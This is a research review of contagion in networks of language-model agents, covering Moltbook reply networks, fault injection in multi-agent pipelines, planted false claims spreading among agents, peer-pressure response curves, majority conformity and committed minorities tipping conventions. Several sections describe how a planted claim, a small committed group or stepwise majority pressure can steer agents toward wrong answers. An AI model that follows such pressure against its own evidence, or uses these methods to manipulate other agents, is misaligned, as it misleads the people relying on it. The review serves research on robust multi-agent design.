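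Clustering on Moltbook also depends on the measure. In the same reply network, two neighbours of an agent were linked 47% of the time with each agent weighted equally, but only 4.3% of the time with each pair of neighbours weighted equally. The figures differ because hubs supply most of the pairs, and a hub's neighbours are mostly not linked to one another. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also finds more clustering than in nearly all the human networks it uses for comparison. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports clustering of only 0.109, but its average degree of 4.164 and density of 0.011 imply a sample of about 380 agents.

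The low figure is probably more informative for behaviour that needs several exposures, since few of a hub's followers would get a second exposure from one another. Accounts also have little time to get repeated exposures. In Price and colleagues' data, 46% of accounts acted only once, and the median account was active for about two and a half minutes.

### Threads as groups

On a forum, many agents read the same post and one another's comments under it, which a network of pairs doesn't capture. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each thread as a group of the author and everyone who commented within an hour. Its data cover 174,458 active agents from January to March 2026.

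They found that 93.5% of posts received no reply. But in Price and colleagues' records, about 93% of posts have at least one comment, probably because those records cover only the first days and mostly the posts that were easiest to find. If so, a typical Moltbook post has no visible effect on anybody, and the comment network describes only the small part of the platform where agents do respond.

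Where groups formed, a few very active agents dominated them. Lu and colleagues scored each group by how similar its members were in the number of groups they joined. A score near 0 means a hub with casual visitors, and 1 means all members joined the same number of groups. Moltbook averaged 0.41, compared with 0.69 for face-to-face contacts at a conference. The score does not measure who read or persuaded whom. Lu and colleagues also flagged 66% of agents as probably coordinated accounts, and they say they cannot tell whether Moltbook's design or its agents produced the pattern.

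One simulation compared how a behaviour spreads through pairs and through groups, using 100 individuals that followed fixed rules. In pairs, each contact with an adopter had a 5% chance of persuading someone. In groups, an individual always adopted if everyone else in its group had, adopted with probability 0.3 if only a majority had, and otherwise did not adopt. When 5% started as adopters, the behaviour reached about 91% of individuals through pairs, but less than 2% stayed with it in groups of three or five. Tipping the population required about 10% initial adopters in groups of three and 15% in groups of five.

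This is the familiar contrast between simple and complex contagion, since the group rules require several adopters at once. The exact shares are less trustworthy. With five adopters among 100 individuals and about 133 random groups of three per round, somebody should end up in a group with two adopters about four times every five rounds, and then adopt for certain. Under the published group rule, adopters never give the behaviour up, so it is unclear why five adopters failed to spread it.

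Lu and colleagues also put language models into groups with fixed shapes and asked them to discuss a norm about stating one's confidence. Under identical conditions, final support ranged from almost no agents with one model to almost all with another. They stress that the structural scores were the same for every model, but this was inevitable because the experimenters assigned agents to threads. The varied outcomes are more informative, because they show that one cannot predict a spread from a system's shape without also knowing how its model responds.

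### Which arrangements let errors through

Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of their six systems, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. The systems had two to five agents, used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and worked on code, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 23.7% in pipelines, 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and 5.5% in hierarchical ones. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to the higher-level agent, which receives several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one.

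Part of the gap may come from which agent was faulty. In the pipelines, the faulty agent wrote the code, so every later step depended on its work. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was one of two debaters before a judge. Two of the six systems, a pipeline and a flat one, did only coding, where faults did the most damage. In some settings the inserted errors improved the result, by up to 12.1% in the system with debaters and a judge.

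A much larger experiment ranked the arrangements differently. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, and in many trials they dropped, delayed or damaged a message between agents. Flat systems still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for pipelines and 3.2% for hierarchies.

| Study | What it measured | Pipeline | Hierarchy or hub | Flat or all-to-all |
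|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | performance lost with one faulty agent | 23.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | tasks completed despite a message fault | 3.3% | 3.2% | 53.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | agents relying on a planted false claim at the end | 92% | 100% | 98% |

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because in both, the systems that held up best gave the deciding agent more than one source for the same fact, whether they were flat or hierarchical. Zhou and colleagues found that flat systems gained almost all of their advantage at one step, where an agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. If that message went missing, the flat system often had another route to the same evidence, and the others did not. At earlier steps the three arrangements differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies,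 the deciding agent also received several versions of an answer.

A second route also helps only if it is free of the fault that hit the first. Zhou and colleagues found that methods for recovering lost evidence failed when the same fault had reached every route. About a fifth of failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76% when only part of a message arrived, since a partial message can look complete and is then harder to notice than a missing one.

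Extra links that help preserve a true message need not stop a false one from spreading. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the planted claim spread to nearly every agent, both in the system built around a hub and in the one where agents talked as equals. Their model treats the spread as a simple contagion in which each neighbour that relies on the claim gets one independent chance per round to pass it on. The fitted curves followed the data closely.

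The estimated chance that a link passes on the claim in a given round fell from 0.92 in the chain to 0.67 around the hub and 0.37 among equals. This chance should stay the same in a pure simple contagion, but would be expected to fall with a fractional threshold. The drop only hints at such a threshold, because Xie and colleagues fitted each arrangement separately and did not test a threshold rule. The claim still spread despite the lower chance. At 0.37 per round, even a single adopting neighbour persuades an agent within five rounds about 90% of the time.

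Their criterion for detecting a growing error works poorly for some network shapes. It compares the rate at which agents drop the claim with the chance per link of passing it on, multiplied by the network's spectral radius, which measures how fast something multiplies as it passes repeatedly around the network. The spectral radius is 20 for 21 agents who all read one another, and about 4.5 for an orchestrator with two-way links to 20 workers. It is zero for a one-way pipeline, because nothing returns to an earlier stage. The criterion would therefore never flag a pipeline, although an error at the start can reach every agent in it.

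Kim and colleagues report error amplification, relative to 1 for a single agent, of 17.2 for independent agents whose outputs are joined together, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for an orchestrator whose workers can also talk to one another, and 4.4 for an orchestrator alone. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. They don't directly measure how errors spread, since the independent agents have the highest figure but never read one another. By the simpler test of how many more tasks a team fails than a single agent, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors.

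Their breakdown by type of error is more useful here. Mistakes that build up through rounding and unit conversion affected 18.3% of work under an orchestrator or in a debate, 26.4% when workers could use both kinds of link, and 20.9 to 24.1% with single agents. Outright contradictions were least common under an orchestrator. This suggests that an agent checking another's work catches inconsistent claims more easily than slightly wrong numbers, which look plausible and which the next agent can copy without a second source.

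### Larger, faster and denser networks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that as AI agents take over roles from people, networks may become larger because software is easy to copy, faster because agents read and act quickly, and denser because a general-purpose agent can connect to many kinds of service.

Greater speed doesn't change any threshold, but it leaves people less time to step in and lets agents reread the same messages more often. Greater density can help or hinder a cascade, depending on whether agents respond to the number or the fraction of their neighbors that have adopted.

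The report also warns of sudden shifts after gradual changes in the links, for example when a developer's update unintentionally connects or disconnects many agents. In Watts's model, the dangerous update could be one that removes links from a dense system. A message can also lead an agent to forward it to others, and then a single exposure may be enough, however many sources the agent has.

The report also warns that many agents may run on a few similar models and so fail together, like the 20 workers misled by one document. Its suggested remedies include monitoring for correlated behaviour and using a wider variety of models.

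Kim and colleagues mixed models in 13 teams on a web-browsing task. Mixed teams under an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and mixed teams that debated did 2.0 points better. The experiment measured task success, not how far errors spread, so it can't show whether mixing models would make a shared fault less likely to spread.

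## Measuring when a language-model agent follows others, 2025 to 2026

The figures for orchestrators, debates and boards used a threshold of 0.18, which Watts chose as an illustration long before language models existed. Researchers can now replace it with a measurement. They describe a situation to a model and ask for its decision hundreds of times. This would not work with a person, who would remember earlier answers. The share of answers in which the model adopts estimates f(m,k), the probability that an agent adopts when m of its k neighbours have.

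In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the probability of an agent changing its answer usually follows an S-shaped curve as peer pressure rises. Light pressure has almost no effect, and then a small increase has a large one. A rule based on either the number or the fraction of adopters can produce this curve, but the two rules lead to opposite predictions about dense networks. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the number of neighbors, k, as well as the number of adopters among them, m.

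### One model, four posts and up to 155 neighbours

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) varied both the number of peers an agent follows (k) and how many of them supported a post (m). The agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The prompt cast the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed it the post, gave it k and m, and asked it to answer YES or NO to resharing. The four posts were one-line political demands to limit migration, to stop it, to defund the police, and to let everybody own a gun.

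The queries covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, with 200 queries for each combination of m and k, or about two million per post. The standard error of each estimate is at most 0.035.

They then simulated networks of 1,000 agents, with a live model query for every decision. Two were Poisson networks with mean degrees of 2 and 5, and the third had hubs and a mean degree of about 6. A random fraction of the agents shared the post at the start. Every other agent decided again each time another of its neighbours shared the post, with no memory of its earlier refusals, and never withdrew a share.

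An agent with m sharing neighbours has therefore had m chances to share, and the probability that it has done so by then is

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)]

An agent might have a 10% chance of sharing when one neighbour has shared, 20% when two have and 30% when three have. The chance that it has shared after responding to all three is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Baumann and Starnini show that the outcome is the same as if each agent had a fixed threshold drawn at random at the start. Threshold theory therefore applies even though no agent has a sharp threshold, and they could use F(m,k) in Gleeson and Cahalane's equation in place of Watts's rule.

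### Between a count and a fraction

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 neighbours share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw 20 of 100 neighbours share it shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction is 20% in both cases, so the fraction alone doesn't determine whether these agents share a post.

The agents don't follow a count rule either. The table gives the half-way fraction, at which an agent is as likely to share as not, as a number of neighbours, with ranges covering the four posts.

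| Neighbours k | Half-way fraction | Sharing neighbours needed | Needed at a fixed threshold of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | about 6–7 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | about 9–15 | 9 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | about 12–18 | 28 |

When the number of neighbours, k, rises from 20 to 152, more than sevenfold, the number of sharers needed to reach the half-way point rises only two- to threefold. The half-way points are for a single decision. Agents get a new chance to share with each additional sharer, so they will often share somewhat before the half-way point.

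For a single seed, the upper edge of Watts's cascade window depends on f(1,k), the probability that an agent with k neighbours adopts when one of them has. This probability replaces ρ_k in the formula for R. When one of its three neighbours had shared a post, the agent shared the gun post 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23% of the time. On the Poisson network with a mean degree of 2, R was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others.

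Agents with two or three neighbours account for about 0.71 of the gun post's 0.79, so the response of agents with four neighbours can't be much above 0.15. If the response keeps falling as the number of neighbours rises, R for this post peaks at about 0.8, near a mean degree of 1.7. None of the four posts would then have a cascade window on a Poisson network, so a single seed could not start a global cascade at any mean degree.

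This conclusion is least secure for dense networks, where even a tiny response rate could sustain a cascade, as the earlier example with mixed thresholds showed. An agent with 152 neighbours can pass a post on to 151 others, so in a network of such agents R exceeds 1 if they follow a single sharer more than 0.7% of the time. Getting no YES in 200 queries only rules out rates above about 1.5%, so for agents with more than about 70 neighbours, 200 queries are too few to show that the cascade window has an upper edge.

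When the seed is a fixed share of the network, agents with more neighbours would be more likely to share under the measured response. Suppose 10% of agents share a post at the start. An agent with 20 neighbours sees two sharers on average, about a third of what it needs for an even chance of sharing. An agent with 152 sees about 15, which is within the range it needs. Under a fixed threshold of 0.18, more neighbours would instead lower the chance of seeing enough seeds, from 13% with 20 neighbours to about 0.1% with 152. If the trend continues, dense links protect these agents against a few isolated seeds but make a seed of a given share more likely to spread.

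### How far the posts spread

Gleeson and Cahalane's equation, with the measured response, gives the smallest seed from which each post reaches half of the network.

| Post | Poisson network, mean degree 2 | Poisson network, mean degree 5 | Network with hubs, mean degree about 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
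| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Raising the mean degree from 2 to 5 made it easier for three of the posts to spread and harder for the fourth, the gun post. On the sparse network, the gun post spread through agents with two or three neighbours, which often followed a single sharer, and it reached about 73% of agents from a seed of 1.6%. The extra links left fewer agents that were this easy to persuade. The other posts rarely persuaded anyone through a single sharer, so the extra links helped them by letting agents see more sharers. Adding links between agents can therefore make one behaviour less likely to spread and another more likely, even with the same model and prompt.

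All four posts needed a smaller seed on the network with hubs than on the Poisson network of similar density. Watts found the opposite for a single random seed, but here the seed is a fraction of the network, as in the model of Beji and colleagues. The hubs here also share a post after only a small fraction of their neighbours have shared it.

### Measuring in one group and predicting for another

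Earlier studies measured a model's response in a group where every agent sees the same number of others, then assumed that every agent responds that way. Baumann and Starnini tested how this affects predictions by treating their response curves as functions of the fraction m/k and averaging them over all the degrees in each network. On the network with hubs, the averaged curve predicted that a seed of 1% or less would take over, but the seed actually needed was 4–13%. Most agents in that network have three to five neighbours. Agents with ten or more are only 11% of the population, but they made up 94% of the average because they have so many different degrees.

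The response measured at 155 neighbours gave worse predictions. When applied to the fraction of neighbours, it predicted that a seed of 0.5% would be enough on every network. When applied to the number of neighbours, it predicted that the posts would barely spread beyond the seed. Weighting the average by how often a cascade reaches agents of each degree roughly halved the average error but increased it in 3 of the 12 combinations of post and network. No correction based on the network alone could remove the error, because its size and even its direction depended on the post. A developer who tests an agent in a team of five therefore can't infer how it will behave on a board with 100 others.

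With the full f(m,k), the predictions matched the simulations closely, including the seed at which each post took off. Baumann and Starnini say this is to be expected, because the agents saw nothing except the post, m and k. The agreement confirms that the equation works on these networks, which have few short loops, but not that the response would be the same in a deployed system. The post about the police spread earlier than its measured response predicted, which is slightly puzzling because the simulations sent the same prompts to the same model.

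### Plausible claims, trusted sources and personas

Banerjee and Moghaddas kept the number of peers at ten and varied the other conditions. Their claims were forecasts such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", which a model can't check but can treat as more or less plausible. They took the scores the model gives to the words ADOPT and DECLINE before it writes either one and converted them into a probability, rather than sampling answers. They mainly used Qwen2.5-3B and repeated the experiments on the larger Mistral 7B.

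Qwen's probability of adopting a claim about a plausible temperature passed one half when three peers described as experts endorsed it. When the peers were described as people known for spreading rumours, this threshold rose to 9.4 peers (a fractional value read off the curve). With no description of the peers, Mistral's threshold was 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The effects of claim, source and persona roughly add up, so a trusted source can make up for an implausible claim. A statistical model with no interactions between the three explained 92% of the variation in thresholds for Qwen and 80% for Mistral.

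The persona, a short description of the agent's character in its instructions, had a particularly strong effect. On Qwen, agents with a credulous persona adopted both plausible and implausible claims after a single peer had. Agents with a sceptical or "hardened" persona never adopted a claim, even when all ten peers had. The claim's plausibility affected adoption only among agents with a trusting persona.

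The standard persona already contained the rule "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", with an exception for clearly false claims, so these curves don't show how a model behaves without instructions. The rule is close to a threshold model in words. The experiment does show that a sentence or two of instructions can move an agent between following anyone and following no one. In the earlier example with mixed thresholds, having a tenth of agents follow any single exposure was enough to remove the upper edge of the cascade window. Hardening every agent has a drawback, because a hardened agent would presumably also ignore ten peers trying to correct it.

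### Thirty agents on clustered and random networks

Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents on a network with an average of six neighbours each, and 12% of them believed a claim at the start. An average of 67% of agents ended up believing it in a clustered ring, compared with 43% in a random network. The figures were 83% and 65% with Mistral, and 62% and 48% with a second kind of claim, about commuting times. All three differences were statistically significant over 100 runs per network.

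This test used a temperature of 36°C because it was near the point where outcomes were uncertain. Nearly all agents adopt highly plausible claims whatever the network, and hardly any adopt absurd ones. The advantage of clustering therefore applies to claims between those extremes. It probably also applies mainly to small groups, because chance refusals matter more on long rings.

The simulation also assumed that agents respond to the fraction of their neighbours who believe, so an agent with three believing neighbours out of six received the probability measured for five peers out of ten. Baumann and Starnini's results show that this assumption can be wrong, and the only model they tested was a Mistral 7B, like the one used here for replication. The assumption probably matters little in the comparison of clustered and random networks, where most agents have about six neighbours, but it matters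 more in the other experiments, which used networks with hubs.

In one experiment, Banerjee and Moghaddas made a claim gradually less plausible and found that its chance of taking over fell from one to zero. They call the range of plausibility in which the claim can take over a cascade window, although Watts's window is a range of mean degree. Near the edge of their window, the same claim took over in some runs and died out in others.

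### Consensus that outlasts the pressure

To test whether a consensus lasts, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve, the probability that an agent keeps a belief as a function of how many peers still hold it. They added agents that never give up the claim, raised their share from zero to 40%, and lowered it to zero again. Once the whole group believed the claim, the group kept believing it after the share returned to zero. The gap between the rising and falling paths was widest for the implausible claim, which needed the largest share of these agents to take hold.

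The test shows only that a consensus survives after the pressure ends. A believing agent's prompt began by stating that the agent currently believed the claim and, if the group fully agreed, added that all ten peers still did. Nothing in the prompt gave the agent a reason to change its mind. The test did not examine whether one thermometer reading, or one agent that checked a forecast, would have broken the consensus.

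### The pull of the majority in larger groups

In these experiments, agents either have a belief or don't. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents two equivalent options instead, named with arbitrary letters. Each agent saw a list of all the others with their current choices and then chose again, without memory or any instruction to agree. If d is the lead of one option, meaning the difference between the shares of agents that support each, the probability of choosing that option was close to

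P = ½ · [1 + tanh(β·d)]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Take a group split 60 to 40, so that d is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent chooses the leading option 60% of the time, which keeps the lead roughly where it is. At β = 0.5 the figure is 55%, so the lead shrinks, and at β = 3 it is 77%, so the lead grows.

A growing lead doesn't guarantee complete agreement. In a unanimous group of N agents, each agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). When N times this probability exceeds one, at least one agent usually disagrees. Full agreement therefore requires β to be above about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

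For most models β fell as groups grew, so groups above a certain size could no longer fully agree in a reasonable time. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000. The models counted about as well in long lists as in short ones, so miscounting alone doesn't explain the decline. All of these models are now old. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026, reports the same pattern, with the limit rising quickly as models become more capable.

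A weaker majority force makes it harder for a large group to agree completely, but it also makes agents more likely to side with a small minority. If 10% of the group supports an option, an agent chooses it 0.8% of the time at β = 3 and 8% of the time at β = 1.5. Baumann and Starnini found that agents with more neighbours need a smaller fraction of them to share before sharing themselves, which they see as consistent with this.

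Group size can also affect which option wins. Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that have to settle on a shared word. According to a summary by the research group NERDS, larger populations were more predictable for every model and pair of words, and some settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured. The size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000. The finding that larger groups agreed more reliably need not contradict De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, because agents here met in random pairs, so a larger population didn't give any agent more neighbours to read. It reduced the role of chance, so a small bias decided the outcome.

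### When the majority outweighs a preference

Options in real systems are rarely equivalent. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects such as energy and social justice, and tested nine models. Nearly all the results fitted the same formula with a bias h added to the lead:

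P = ½ · [1 + tanh(β·(d + h))]

An agent is as likely to choose an option as not when d = −h, or when a share (1 − h)/2 of the group supports it. That share is 30% with a bias of h = 0.4 and 50% with no bias. The bias therefore lowers or raises the threshold, as plausibility did in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments.

A strong enough majority can keep a group on the side its members would not otherwise choose, provided the bias isn't too large for β. According to the formula, a majority in a large group can outweigh a bias indefinitely if the bias is below about 0.27 at β = 2 or 0.43 at β = 3. Simulations that began with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side agreed with this prediction. The bias was small enough in more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. With Gemma, a group always returned to renewable energy over fossil fuels, but on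 a question about gender it stayed with the opinion it normally rejected if about 90% of agents started there.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for such outcomes, in which a group holds the opposite of what it would choose starting from an even split. These outcomes aren't necessarily harmful. They also found, with larger models, that groups stayed on the new side after agents with fixed opinions had left, as in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment.

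### Tests on current models

Most of these models are small or old, and current ones may not follow others in the same way. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. They adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had done so.

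Each model filled in a missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, which showed how often it used each word. It then chose between words in a multiple-choice question, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen the word it had picked less often.

When the other participants gave a word the model sometimes used itself, a single participant raised that word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the model had never used the word but it was close in meaning to the model's most common answer, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. For words with a very different meaning, the shift was practically zero at every group size.

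The participants always agreed, so the fraction in favour was 100% at every group size. An agent that responded only to fractions would have followed one participant as often as ten. Instead, the shift grew with group size up to five participants and then levelled off, which is further evidence that the number of participants matters as well as the fraction. In Watts's model, dissenters stop cascades in densely connected networks, but this design can't show what effect even one dissenter would have.

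Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. They didn't test this, but it would fit Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that teams catch contradictions more easily than slightly wrong numbers.

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that gave models visual tasks like Asch's. The models answered every question correctly when alone, but began to give wrong answers when the prompt reported that a group of others had done so. They did this more often if the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". The results may differ from those of the sentence test because of the models, the task or the use of images. The labels matter for linked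 agents because their neighbours are usually chatbots, so experiments that call the neighbours "peers" or "friends" may overstate how readily agents follow one another.

### What a stated count leaves out

In nearly all these experiments, the prompt tells the agent how many others have adopted. A deployed agent has to infer the number from messages, which may repeat one another, come from a single source or leave out those who disagree. Messages also contain arguments, and Baumann and Starnini cite research in which the arguments swayed agents more than the sender's identity did. A good argument from one agent might therefore lead another to adopt when simply being told that one agent has adopted would not.

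The wording of the answer options can also affect the measurement. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia used letters because models strongly preferred the label "Yes" to "No". Baumann and Starnini's agents answered YES or NO, so their measured response may include some of this preference, although that response was close to zero when few neighbours had shared.

Most of the agents also had no memory. Baumann and Starnini's formula for repeated exposure requires each decision to be independent of the last, and they point out that it would not hold for agents with memory. An agent that remembers declining a claim might decline again for consistency, and the formula would then overstate the spread, or it might treat each new request as added pressure, and the formula would understate it.

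Finally, the agents had little at stake. They reshared slogans, guessed temperatures and picked words or letters, and none had to break an instruction to follow the others. De Marzo told Dolan that his set-up had "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer", and that he would expect goals or rewards to make agreement easier. None of these studies tested that, and it is an open question whether an agent with strategic aims of its own would respond to others in the same way.

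A developer can avoid some of these problems by measuring f(m,k) on the agent's real prompts, with real messages in place of the counts. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the number of neighbours. In a team of 20, no agent has more than 19 neighbours, so there are 190 combinations of m and k, and running 200 queries for each takes 38,000 queries per behaviour. Precision is also less of a problem in a team this small than in dense networks. With 19 neighbours per agent, R exceeds 1 only if an agent follows a single adopter more than about 5.6% of the time, and 200 queries are enough to detect a rate that high.

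## Committed minorities and hubs: tipping conventions among AI agents, 2018 to 2026

Watts's cascades start in a population where nobody has adopted anything, and individuals who adopt never go back. But when agents already share a convention, such as a file format or a name for a project, every meeting with someone who still uses it pulls a convert back, so lone converts tend to revert. Replacing the convention depends on a committed minority of individuals who never give way. The critical mass is the smallest such minority, as a share of the population, that overturns the convention.

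Committed agents need not be hostile. An agent whose instructions specify a date format, or one running on an outdated configuration file, would keep using its convention whatever the others did.

### The naming game

Most experiments on this problem use the naming game, in which individuals meet in pairs and try to use the same word for the same thing. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006) introduced a simple version. Each agent keeps a list of words, and one agent in each pair says a word from its list. If the other agent also has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the other agent adds it. With only two words, an agent knows one, the other or both. The review *Network resilience* (2020) puts the critical mass for this game at about 10% in a fully mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017)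 gives a range of 10 to 40% when individuals differ in how committed they are.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game to language models. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a word at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ. An agent's prompt lists both agents' words and the scores from its last few meetings, usually five. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, so the agent has a reason to agree with its current partner but none to seek a general consensus.

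The table shows four agents that run on Llama 3.1 70B and choose between the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, the model chooses M 51% of the time. In this example, agent 1 first meets agent 2 while agent 3 meets agent 4. Then agent 1 meets agent 3 while agent 2 meets agent 4.

| Agent | First meeting | Second meeting | Chance of saying M in the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | said Q, heard M (−50) | said M, heard M (+100) | 100% |
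| 2 | said M, heard Q (−50) | said Q, heard M (−50) | 85% |
| 3 | said M, heard M (+100) | said M, heard M (+100) | 99.9% |
| 4 | said M, heard M (+100) | said M, heard Q (−50) | 16% |

The agents mostly keep a word that has just worked and switch to their partner's word after a failure, but they also favor M over Q. Agent 2, which failed with M and then with Q, chooses M 85% of the time, while an agent that failed with Q and then with M chooses Q only 45% of the time. This preference appears only once agents have some history, and it makes M more likely to become the convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention of this pair and Q the weak one.

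### Why there is a tipping point

A simple rule shows how a minority can win. Suppose each ordinary agent says whichever word most of its last five partners said, and a share p of the population always says the new word. Let s be the chance that a randomly met partner says the new word. The chance that at least three of five partners did so is

g(s) = 10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵

A partner says the new word if it is committed, or if it is an ordinary agent with such a memory, so s settles where

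s = p + (1 − p)·g(s)

With 10% committed agents, s, the share of all agents using the new word, settles at about 11%. About 1% of ordinary agents are using the new word at any moment, and each soon returns to the old one. With 20% committed agents, the equation has no solution at low s, because each rise in s converts enough agents to raise it again, until all have switched. The tipping point is about 16.5% committed agents. It falls to 11% if agents remember three meetings and rises to 24% if they remember eleven.

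If only one side has committed agents, a finite population will eventually adopt their word by chance, whatever the committed fraction p, because consensus on that word is the only state the two-word naming game can't leave, as *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) points out. The tipping point separates fast change from change too slow to matter. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) found that the time to consensus grows logarithmically with population size above the tipping point and exponentially below it.

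### About a quarter, among people

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could change a group's convention in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to insist on another.

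The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, one group had less than 25% confederates and the other had 25% or more. All five groups below 25% kept their convention, including one with 21%. In those groups, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the last round, and the converts went back to the old one. In all five groups with 25% or more, most ordinary players switched. In one pair, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

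In the experiment, the tipping point for these players was between 21% and 25%. A model in which people choose the word most likely to match, based on their last 12 meetings, gives a tipping point of 24.3% for large populations. With memories of nine to 13 meetings, the model predicted 80% of the players' choices. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal, and shorter memories lower the tipping point in their model.

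### From one agent to two-thirds, among language models

The critical mass varied far more among language models. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations of 24 or 48 agents in full agreement on one of two letters, then added agents that always said the other. The critical mass ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, which is one agent in a population of 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B, which is a majority. Llama 3.1 agents left the weak convention without any committed agents.

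Overturning a strong convention took more committed agents than overturning a weak one. A population's resistance to change therefore depends on which of two equally useful words it has adopted, and testing a single agent with no history may not reveal which word is the strong one.

These populations were small because every decision required a call to a model. In their study of group size, Flint et al. avoided repeated calls by storing the models' choice probabilities in a table. An agent that remembers up to five meetings with two possible words has only 1,365 possible memories, so they queried each model once per memory for the probabilities of the two words. Simulated agents then looked up their choices in the table. The results closely matched those from live models.

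This method produced their results on reversed preferences and on the predictability of larger populations. Single Llama agents, for example, preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African", the strong convention, in 63% of runs at the smallest of the four population sizes tested and in all runs at the largest.

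Those populations started without a convention, and populations that start on the disfavoured side may behave differently. De Marzo and colleagues, who studied opposing opinions, repeated some measurements with groups of 20 to 500. As groups got larger, the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew slightly, while the bias towards the preferred opinion tended to shrink. Larger groups that start on the disfavoured side should therefore be at least as likely as smaller ones to stay there.

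### Routes through a third word

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass for every pair among eight emotion words, in both directions. It tested four open models in large, fully mixed populations whose agents remembered three meetings. For one pair, with a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could replace the first word with the second, but the reverse took more than 63%. Another pair was nearly balanced, at 21% and 29%.

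Such differences can make it easier to replace a word in two steps than in one. Suppose that replacing word A with B takes a committed group of 40% of the population, but replacing A with C takes 15% and C with B takes 20%. A group that promotes C and then switches to B needs only 20%. Two separate groups, one for each step, need 35% in total, still under 40%. Flint and colleagues found indirect routes that avoided the need for a committed majority, and others that established a word no committed group could establish directly.

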